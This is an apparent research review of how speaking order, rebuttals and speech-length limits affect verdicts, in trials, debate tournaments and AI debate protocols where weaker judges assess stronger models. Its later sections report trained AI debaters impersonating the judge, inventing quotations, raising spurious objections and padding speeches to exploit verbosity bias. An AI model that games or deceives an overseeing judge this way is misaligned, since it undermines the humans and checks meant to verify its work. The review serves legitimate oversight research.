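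People who rate guilt as more likely do not always convict more often. In *Law and order effects* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2022), 407 law students read a murder case. Late evidence had more influence on how likely they thought the defendant was to be guilty, but the order did not affect how often they convicted.

All these experiments changed the order of evidence or witnesses. In a real trial, jurors have already heard the evidence when the lawyers close, so the last speech could have a smaller or different effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) tested closing arguments directly in *Combined Anchoring*, though for sentences rather than verdicts. They gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file in which both sides ended by demanding a prison term. When the prosecution asked for 153 months and the defence for 75, the average sentence was 102.9 months with the prosecution first and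 102.6 with the defence first. The size of the demands did matter. When the prosecution spoke first, lowering its demand from 153 months to 105 reduced the average sentence to 89.5.

Speaking second can even be a handicap for a defence lawyer who is influenced by the prosecution's demand. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005), in *The Last Word in Court*, found that defence lawyers moved the sentence they recommended towards the one the prosecution had just demanded, which left them less able to offset it. Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote the demands themselves, so their experiment could not detect this effect. A rule that gives the defence the last word therefore may not give it the full benefit of going last.

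### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the answer may be how often jurors have to state an opinion. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose conviction for murdering her two sons was later overturned. Each side had four pieces of evidence. One group rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other only after each set of four.

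In the group that judged step by step, the final estimate averaged 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's evidence came last. Verdicts shifted in the same direction. In the other group, the order made no significant difference to the estimates or the verdicts.

A second experiment, with 93 people in the analysis, combined the two methods. Participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then saw the second side's evidence all at once. The final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that chance could explain. Evidence therefore gained extra weight from coming last only when people judged it one piece at a time.

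Revising an opinion step by step can produce a recency effect. Suppose a juror starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, then moves halfway towards certainty of guilt after the prosecution's case and halfway towards certainty of innocence after the defence's. If the defence speaks last, the juror's estimate rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%, which favours the defence. If the prosecution speaks last, the estimate falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%, which favours the prosecution.

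A juror who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion whichever side speaks first. Suppose the juror starts at a 50% probability of guilt. The prosecution's evidence is four times as likely to exist if the defendant is guilty, and the defence's evidence is four times as likely to exist if the defendant is innocent. The prosecution's evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by four and the defence's divides them by four, so the juror finishes at 50% in either order.

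However, the step-by-step group did not behave like the first juror. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Given those answers, participants revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but their conclusions still depended on the order of the evidence. This suggests that order affected how strong the evidence seemed more than how participants combined it.

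The group that judged whole sets may instead have done something like build a single story that explained all the evidence. In the story model developed by Pennington and Hastie from the 1980s onwards, jurors arrange evidence into an account of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best. The effect of order then depends on how easily jurors can form a story from the evidence. Pennington and Hastie found that evidence in chronological order persuaded mock jurors more than the same evidence in a random order. Chronological order also led to verdicts more in line with the evidence than arrangement by legal issue did, according to *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury verdict procedures. Of the findings on order in court, this one comes closest to showing a gain in accuracy. Trials usually present evidence witness by witness, which breaks up the story, because one witness may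 know about the morning of the crime and the following week but nothing in between.

How often people give an opinion cannot explain every result. In the second experiment of Engel and colleagues, participants who gave no opinion until the end still showed a strong recency effect. The regression results imply that about 28% convicted when the evidence for innocence came last and 55% when the evidence for guilt did. Asking the other participants for a halfway opinion did not change the size of the effect, but in the Polish cases a halfway rating strengthened it.

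*Save the last dance for me* (2005) found that later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest received higher ratings whether juries scored each song immediately or all of them at the end. Later figure skaters also did better. Singers and skaters do not answer each other's arguments, so the advantage of going later cannot come from rebuttal in these contests.

Access to the evidence may matter as much as the timing of the judgment. Engel and colleagues' participants saw each item once, and Costabile and Klein traced their recency effect to memory. Imhoff and Nickolaus's law students had a printed booklet and could turn back a page, and they showed no order effect. No experiment here varied access by itself, so this remains a guess, but it would be easy to test. If the guess is right, a written record would protect a judge from order effects more than any change in who speaks last.

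Delay can reverse the recency effect. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes a general pattern in which people favour the latest information when they answer soon after receiving it, and the earliest when they answer much later. A half-hour online experiment may therefore overstate the recency effect in a trial where the jury deliberates for days. The subject of the case could also matter. Lind (1982), in *Psychology of Courtroom Procedure*, concluded from earlier studies that recency effects are likely when a decision depends on general issues, but not when it depends on someone's personal characteristics.

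Some researchers have suggested that the effect of order depends on the medium, with jurors who see witnesses favouring what came last and those who read a file favouring what came first. But Crimiscope, a Swiss criminology bulletin, points out that two studies with written material, nearly seventy years apart, both found that people favoured what came last.

Courts control some of these conditions. Several American states let jurors discuss the case among themselves before they have heard all the evidence. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, describes research in which these discussions gave the evidence jurors heard afterwards more influence on the verdict. A rule about when jurors may talk can therefore change how much a side gains by speaking last.

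### Speaking positions in tournaments

Someone has to speak last in a tournament debate too, and each format tries to make up for it. In policy debate, an American format for teams of two, the affirmative side speaks first and last. In exchange, the negative side gets two consecutive speeches in the middle, separated only by questions. In the high-school version, these speeches last eight and five minutes, and the affirmative then has five minutes to answer both.

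Lincoln–Douglas debate, which is one against one, gives each side thirteen minutes but divides them differently. The affirmative speaks for six, four and three minutes, and the negative for seven and six. The affirmative again has the first and last word, but it has only four minutes to answer the negative's seven-minute speech and three minutes for its last speech.

In the World Schools format, each side gives three eight-minute speeches and then a four-minute reply speech that sums up the debate. The opposition gives the last main speech and the first reply, so it speaks for twelve minutes in a row before the proposition closes. Replies may not introduce new arguments, which matters in the final speech because the other side would have no chance to answer them.

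In public forum debate, the winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a speaking position, and the other team makes the other choice. British Parliamentary debate has four teams, two on each side. There are no reply speeches, and the second opposition team always speaks last. Organisers rotate teams through the four positions over several rounds so that no team keeps drawing the same one.

Two collections of debates outside these formats give a rough idea of how often each side wins. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) covers 118 debates held by Intelligence Squared, an American series in which experts argue before a live audience. The side for the motion won 60, or 51%. *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024) reports that the side against the motion won 65% of debates on debate.org, a website where readers voted on who had made the more convincing arguments. That figure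 excludes ties and debates with fewer than five voters.

Neither number isolates the effect of speaking order. The side against a motion may win more often because attacking a proposal is easier than defending it, people propose motions that are hard to defend, or stronger debaters choose that side. An even split could also hide an advantage for the last speaker if something else favoured the other side. To separate these causes, researchers would need equally good teams to debate the same motion with only the order reversed. They can do that with AI models, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that the second debater tended to win when the models took turns. Neither collection covers the tournament formats above, so neither shows whether those formats' adjustments work.

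Even perfect data on wins would not measure accuracy, because the winning side can be wrong. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) explains that Intelligence Squared polls the audience before and after each debate and awards the win to the side whose share of the vote grew more. In a debate on whether "Millennials don't stand a chance", support for the motion rose by 20 percentage points and opposition by 5. The side supporting the motion won, but the result did not establish whether the motion was true. *Winning on the Merits* defines the winner as the side with more votes at the end. If a side fell from 70% to 65% and the opposing side gained those 5 points, the first side would win under this definition but lose under Intelligence Squared's.

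### What randomising the order can and cannot repair

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks last, and 60% of the time when it speaks first. The judge hears 100 debates between side A and side B, and each side is correct in 50.

If A always speaks last, the judge is right in 40 of the debates where A is correct and 30 of those where B is. A also wins the 20 debates where the judge wrongly rejects B, for a total of 60 wins. Tossing a coin before each debate to decide who speaks last gives the averages in the last row.

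| Who speaks last | Right when A is correct | Right when B is correct | Debates A wins | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 | 70% |
| Always B | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 | 70% |
| Random | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 | 70% |

Randomising makes the contest fair, since both sides win half the debates and have the same chance of winning when correct. But the judge still gets 30 debates in 100 wrong, as randomising only moves errors from one side to the other.

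Holding every debate twice, before two judges who hear it in opposite orders, doesn't raise the average accuracy either. If their errors are independent, both are right in 48% of debates, both are wrong in 8%, and they disagree in 44%. Settling the disagreements with a coin toss gives the right verdict in another 22% of debates, for a total of 70% again. The second hearing does help identify which verdicts to trust, because when the two judges agree, they are right 86% of the time.

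Randomising the speaking order can even reduce accuracy. Suppose A is correct in 70 of 100 debates. If A always speaks last, the judge is right in 56 of those 70 and in 18 of the other 30, or 74% overall, compared with 70% under a random order. The fixed order gains four points by favouring the side that is usually right, but it makes the judge wrong more often when B is correct. The gain disappears if A is correct in only half the debates, and becomes a loss if A is correct in fewer.

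Convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which is a reason to prefer a fixed speaking order in criminal trials. Suppose the same judge tries 50 guilty and 50 innocent defendants under each order. When the prosecution speaks last, the judge convicts 40 guilty people and 20 innocent ones. When the defence speaks last, the judge convicts 30 guilty people and 10 innocent ones. Both orders produce 30 wrong verdicts, but the second convicts 10 fewer innocent people and acquits 10 more guilty ones. Engel and colleagues recommend this trade, and choosing the order by coin toss would achieve only half of it on average.

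To raise accuracy above 70%, a court or tournament has to know why the correct side does better when it speaks last. If judges forget the earlier speech, a transcript might bring the 60% accuracy when the correct side speaks first closer to the 80% when it speaks last. But the correct side may also do better because its last speech exposes a false claim that would otherwise go unanswered. In that case, a rule that took the last reply away from both sides could lower the 80% to 60%, and the judge would treat both sides equally but be wrong more often.

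### A neutral order of proof

*Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) proposes that a neutral person write an opening "statement of the dispute" to replace the two partisan opening statements. The same person, rather than the parties, would decide the order of the witnesses, aiming for clarity, efficiency and neutrality, so the prosecution would no longer present its whole case before the defence began. The parties could agree on changes. The presiding judge would do this work in a jury trial, but a magistrate judge or an appointed master would do it in a trial without a jury, so that the person who arranged the evidence would not also decide the case.

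Spottswood is mainly concerned about primacy, the advantage of going first. On this account, jurors remember early evidence better and, once they have a working theory, interpret later facts to fit it. Most of the experiments since 1972 suggest that going last is the advantage instead, and in Engel and colleagues' experiments, early leanings did not determine the verdict. These results weaken the argument for mixing the two sides' witnesses, but not necessarily the proposal itself, because mixing would also stop either party from having the last block of evidence. In Engel and colleagues' second experiment, alternating the evidence produced a conviction rate between those of the two orders that kept each side's evidence together.

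The findings on story order offer a better reason to expect a gain in accuracy. A neutral person could arrange witnesses so that the jury hears events roughly as they happened, which neither party has much reason to do for the other's case. But the parties often disagree about what the story is. Starting with the defendant's debts suggests a motive for theft, while starting with a faulty safe suggests a different culprit. Whoever writes the opening statement has to choose where to start, and jurors may trust a neutral account more than a lawyer's.

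Spottswood suggests trying the new procedure in randomly selected jurisdictions and measuring its effect on outcomes, costs and the parties' satisfaction. That experiment would show whether the procedure changed verdicts, but not whether it made them more accurate. Mock trials could help test accuracy if researchers wrote two versions of each case, one with a guilty defendant and one with an innocent defendant, and compared the neutral order with the usual order in both.

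## Turn order and rebuttal rounds in AI debates

Researchers can rerun an AI debate with one rule changed, which a court cannot do with a trial. They can reverse the speaking order, have both sides speak at once, or delete the rebuttals and ask the judge for a new verdict.

### Simultaneous turns and swapped positions

When debaters take turns, whoever speaks second in the final round can answer the opponent's last speech, and the opponent cannot reply. Many AI protocols avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time. In each round they see the speeches from earlier rounds, but not the one the opponent is writing.

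The judge has to read one speech before the other, and AI judges often favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues noticed this in their judges and recommended presenting each debate twice, with the positions swapped. According to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, the correct answer always came first in Khan and colleagues' trials without swapping. A judge that preferred the first answer would therefore have looked more accurate than it was.

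In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had each pair of models debate every question twice, swapping answers in between, and averaged the judge's confidence over both debates. They did this to rank the models fairly, because some answers are easier to defend than others and a model could otherwise win by being given the easier one.

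Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether such precautions affect judge accuracy. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were equally capable or weaker models. Accuracy did not differ significantly between sequential and simultaneous turns. Holding every debate in both orders took twice the computation, left average accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced its variance. Many judges favoured one position, more so in debate than in the other protocols, but the team concluded that randomising the positions was enough.

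Glazer and Rubinstein's model had suggested that taking turns would help, since the judge then erred in three of 32 states instead of five. But each debater in the model could make only one argument. Over three rounds of simultaneous speeches, each debater can already answer two of the opponent's three speeches. Taking turns adds only a chance for the second debater to answer the opponent's last speech. The earlier finding that the second AI debater tends to win is also compatible with this result, since it concerns wins and not the judge's accuracy.

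### Group discussions that end in a vote

AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. There is no judge, and the models aren't assigned sides. Speaking order can matter more here, because a model that starts with the right answer may abandon it before the vote, whereas a debater with an assigned side keeps arguing for it whatever the opponent says.

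In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The three models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the group's answer was the majority answer in the last round. The researchers compared groups in which the strong model spoke first with groups in which it spoke last, using ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions.

Influence was measured on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the group chose one of the two. The group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first, but 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. About 45% of questions met the conditions for measuring influence, so the order changed whose answer prevailed on roughly nine questions in 100. The net loss was only about two correct answers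 per 100 questions, since the weak models were sometimes right.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, a committee also did worse when its ablest member spoke last, but that member overrode the others, whereas here the strong model gave way to weaker ones. Instructing the strong model to be less agreeable recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy by 1.6 percentage points when it spoke last. Also making the weaker models more deferential gave the strong model still more influence, but accuracy was almost a percentage point lower than when only the strong model was changed. Even with the strong model last, the groups were more accurate than that model working alone, which was right 62.3% of the time, so simply following it could have lowered their accuracy.

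The first speaker has an advantage because it shapes what the others say. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models wrote answers independently, then read them in an order that the researchers varied. Answers that came later in the text had more influence. A group of models can therefore show a primacy effect when speaking in turn, even though the models show a recency effect when reading.

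How strongly models conform depends on the model and the protocol. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models assign blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels posted on Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, they agreed immediately in 66% of cases. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, they agreed immediately in nearly 90%. When GPT-4.1 answered first, the figure was 40%.

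GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict under simultaneous turns (at most 3.1% of cases), but it was the most conformist of the three models under sequential turns. Each earlier speaker who gave a particular verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by about nine, but hardly changed Claude's odds. These disputes have no correct answers, so the experiment measures conformity, not accuracy.

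Models changed their verdicts less often when Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to concentrate on convincing their opponent. Debaters with assigned sides have even less opportunity to conform. But in some judged debates, a critic reads a solution before deciding whether to agree with it, and might accept the proposer's mistake. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom by inventing flaws in correct ones. This could be due to conformity or to the difficulty of finding the flaws.

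### One round or several

In the first experiments with human debaters and judges, debate did not significantly improve judge accuracy, with or without rebuttals. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, followed by *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. The second format added a turn for replies, which should help the judge by testing what the other side has said.

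Michael and colleagues' experiment at New York University used questions from the same collection of stories and did find an advantage for debate. Arnesen and colleagues report that Michael's team attributed the advantage to their debates being longer, more flexible and more interactive. All three changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison with 2022 how much the extra rounds contributed.

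Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut debates between AI debaters from three rounds to one, which removed every reply. Judge accuracy did not change significantly, and Khan and colleagues had found the same on the hidden stories. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues considered this a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, but added that models might learn to use the later rounds better during training.

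### Two sides without a reply

To find out how much of debate's advantage comes from refutation, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with double consultancy and an intermediate format they call ensembled consultancy.

They trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and another to persuade the judge as a lone consultant. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts. Each debate had two rounds of simultaneous speeches, so debaters could rebut each other only in the second. The figures below are averages over several stages of the debaters' or consultants' training.

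| Protocol | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who defends the wrong answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | The same two cases, read together | 75% |
| Debate | Two cases whose authors could read and answer each other's openings | 77% |

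Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but only two points more accurate than with double consultancy, which involves no refutation. Those two points may come from a difference in training, because the models in the double consultancy had trained as lone consultants and those in the debate had trained against an opponent. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates.

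One of the published transcripts suggests why the replies had so little effect. The debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and the other says they hope to make money. Each debater begins the second round by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The judge cannot read the story, so the matching accusations do little to help the judge decide which quotation has been misread.

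Training against an opponent did make a difference. By the end, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, and judges of their debates were four points more accurate. The consultants also became more persuasive, but they quoted less and took 98% of the quotations in their second speech from their first. Judges became no better at telling when the consultants were wrong. Knowing that an opponent will present competing evidence may therefore improve a speech even if the opponent never answers it.

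### When the critic's first message is enough

In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so there is no hidden text to quote. The critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The proposer and critic then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct. Consultancy uses the same procedure without the critic.

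Three of the five pairings of debater and judge worked on 976 competitive programming problems. The other two worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

Adding a critic improved macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores on correct and wrong solutions, in three of the five pairings. The gain was 14.0 points for Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B on programming, 14.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash on the puzzles, and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. The changes in the other two pairings could be due to chance. A simpler judge prompt improved the consultancy verdicts and cut the Qwen gain to 7.3 points.

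In all three successful pairings, nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. When the judge saw only the solution and that message, it reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A later account of the project, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), adds three pairings on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for each version, and the last column shows how many percentage points more accurate the judge was after a full debate than after a full consultancy.

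| Task | Debater / judge | Full debate | Solution and first critique | Full consultancy | Solution only | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 (not significant) |
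| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 (not significant) |

Rebuttals changed macro-F1 by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth, the weakest pairing on mathematics, the score was 0.05 lower with rebuttals.

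Some of the gains also look smaller against the "solution only" column, where the judge read the solution without any speeches. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better after a debate than after a consultancy, but no better than with the solution alone, so the critic only made up for the damage that the proposer's one-sided defence had done. For the stronger Qwen pairing on mathematics, debate beat consultancy by about 15 points but the solution alone by only five.

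A reader of the online account objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge just for dividing its verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the stronger Qwen pairing on programming. For each protocol, they calculated the score of a judge that accepted solutions at random, but as often as the real judge did. The random judge's scores differed by about one point between protocols, while the real judge's differed by 14. Plain accuracy also rose significantly in the same five rows where macro-F1 did.

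### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is from the solution alone. The judge must also check the criticism independently, not just summarise it.

Debate can fail even when checking a solution is easier than finding one. In every pairing in the paper, the debater model was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, including the two pairings where debate failed. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, so it could give the judge little help.

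The team tested the second condition by reviewing a sample of correct verdicts and counting how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so at least 78% of the time in every protocol. The gpt-oss judge on programming did so in 67–82% of reviewed verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. With a critic, these judges tended to report that the two sides disagreed and choose between them without testing the objection.

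Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The researchers call the pattern a hypothesis because it is based on five pairings.

The judge also may not have checked the critic's work independently. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, as it would if the judge simply copied the critic. Elasky and colleagues later reported that the stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers still concluded that much of the benefit probably comes from the judge accepting a better-informed critic's conclusions without checking them. Such a judge would have little protection against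 a critic that learned to mislead it.

Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate in the programming experiments, though it closed most of that gap in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories. A judge who cannot see the story needs evidence, and two advisers supply more of it than one. In the programming experiments, the judge could already see the whole problem and needed someone to find the mistake, which a second advocate may not do.

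### Rebuttals during training

Except for the training results of Arnesen and colleagues, all the results on critics and rebuttals so far concern a judge's verdicts on debates between fixed models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when debaters are trained with those verdicts as rewards.

Researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In the simplest version, A, the model writes a solution, a weaker, unchanging judge votes on it eight times, and the model's reward is the share of favourable votes. In AB, the same model also plays a critic, whose reward is the share of votes against the solution. ABA adds a rebuttal in which the model defends its solution, and both the critique and the rebuttal have a word limit. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

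On problems the model had not trained on, its solutions reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% under A and 74.7% under AB. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between A and answer-key training. The two-point gain is modest, and the researchers attach more importance to the fact that, as training continued, accuracy fell under A but stayed near its peak under AB. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that holds its peak is much safer to use.

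Without a critic, the model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's explanations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks did not become common, although the model still skipped steps in its reasoning.

How much the rebuttal helped depended on the judge's strength. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. This judge stayed reliable longest under ABA, then AB, then A, and the model's accuracy ranked in the same order. With the rebuttal (ABA), the weakened judge produced a model almost as accurate as the one the normal judge produced under AB. In preliminary experiments with the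 normal judge, the rebuttal added no benefit because the critic had already kept the judge's performance steady.

The speeches in these debates were often dishonest. Against the weakened judge under AB, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim that the proposer had misread the question. When the proposer was allowed a rebuttal, it used capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had under AB, and its verdicts improved.

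Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, because the untrained model could already solve most of them. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues had limited how much the model could reason.

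A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%. The critic then learns to attack every solution, and the judge accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 62.5%, but training still favours correct solutions because they are much more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward.

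### Choosing the best of many speeches

Training runs take a lot of compute, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, looked for an approximation that needs less. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, they generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. They then chose the highest-scoring solutions, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

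The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, when there was no critic, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy. With a critic, it raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. The rebuttal also helped on the puzzles. On the formal proofs, it made the proposer win more often but lowered accuracy, so the proposer was using it to persuade the judge to accept bad proofs.

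The gains on programming and puzzles were larger than those from giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to reason in. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones brought no measurable improvement, though with so few questions, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

One example shows how an accurate rebuttal could mislead a judge. The task was to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposed program used a formula that matched the sample answer but was wrong in general. For a star with two arms of length one, it gives 6 steps. In the strongest critique, the critic claimed the right number was 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The right number is 5, because the first step from the center reaches one end and crossing to the other takes four more on average. The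 critic was right to reject the formula but had miscalculated the counterexample. A rebuttal could have pointed out that mistake and led the judge to accept a wrong program.

Arcadia Alignment found an ordinary, untrained critic sufficient, but in preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a critic that did not learn gave results no better than having no critic. They therefore consider it essential to train the proposer and critic together. The results may differ because a long training run gives a proposer many chances to exploit a fixed critic's blind spots, while picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives it few.

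### Why a rebuttal may matter only in some debates

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdict, while the DeepMind team found that they helped a weakened judge. Both findings can be true because the first concerns verdicts on a fixed model's work and the second concerns the accuracy of a model that has learned from thousands of verdicts. The two studies' rebuttals also responded to different criticisms, which may be another reason the results differ.

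Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A critic who is free to agree might object to 25 of the 30 wrong solutions and 3 of the correct ones. A judge who followed this critic would accept five wrong solutions and reject three correct ones. The proposer defends every solution, so its rebuttals could correct at most three of these eight mistakes, the false rejections. A critic rewarded only for winning might object to all 100 solutions. A judge who followed that critic would reject all 70 correct solutions, and the proposer's rebuttals could correct up to 70 mistakes.

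The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree and seldom invented flaws. The DeepMind critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The Arcadia Alignment experiment did not train its critics but instructed them not to concede, and rebuttals helped on two of its three tasks. These results suggest that the critic's behaviour may matter more than whether the models are in training.

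Rebuttals do not seem to become useful just because the judge is weak. The weakest judges in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues gained nothing from them, and a rebuttal may mislead such a judge as easily as a critique does. No experiment here varied the critic's honesty and the judge's strength separately. A future experiment could do so by taking debates from early and late in a training run and having a strong and a weak judge decide each debate with and without its rebuttals.

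## Limits on the length of speeches

A longer speech gives a debater room to explain a subtler point, such as an error in a proof that matters only three steps later. But the judge has to read all of it, and a judge who is impressed by length will reward padding. Designers can limit the length of each speech, the whole debate or the quoted evidence, with different effects.

### Limits on each speech

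In early training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic had no length limit when critiquing the proposer's mathematics. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer speeches regardless of content. A critic that nearly always wins also spoils the proposer's training, because correct and wrong solutions earn almost the same low reward.

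The researchers then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit the proposer's original solution. They stated the limit in the prompt and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. These limits kept the game balanced, and the accuracy gain from adding a critic was measured in runs that used them.

The proposer reached a similar peak accuracy under all three limits, though the experiment could have missed a small difference with so few runs. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained steady.

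The researchers think a debater trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge. They also think a critic with so little space may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly, though they did not measure how often this happened. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that it mattered little on these problems, perhaps because a critic can often point to a mathematical mistake in a sentence. A flaw in a large program or a long legal argument may take more room to explain, and very short claims, of 250 characters for example, can be ambiguous.

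In a separate experiment without a critic, the proposer had to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format diverted the proposer's effort from the mathematics, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the numbering and the length limit.

### How strongly judges favour length

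Because of verbosity bias, Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether a new method for improving their debaters produced better arguments or only longer ones. They held a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the wordier debaters earned higher ratings. For the main experiments, they asked for 100 words and rejected speeches under 70 words or over 150. Consultants could write twice as much per speech, so that debate couldn't beat consultancy just by giving the judge more to read.

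The tournament measured who won, not whether the judge was right. In a preliminary experiment with human judges, the team also compared speeches of 80–110 words with speeches of 300–350. Accuracy in debates was between 86% and 92% across all the team's main and preliminary experiments with GPT-4 models, which suggests that length made no large difference. Of 16 judges who answered a survey, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, but they may not have judged them more accurately.

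More recent measurements of AI judges seem to contradict each other. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models, including the same five, on 2,391 comparisons between ordinary chatbot answers, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

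| Judge | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
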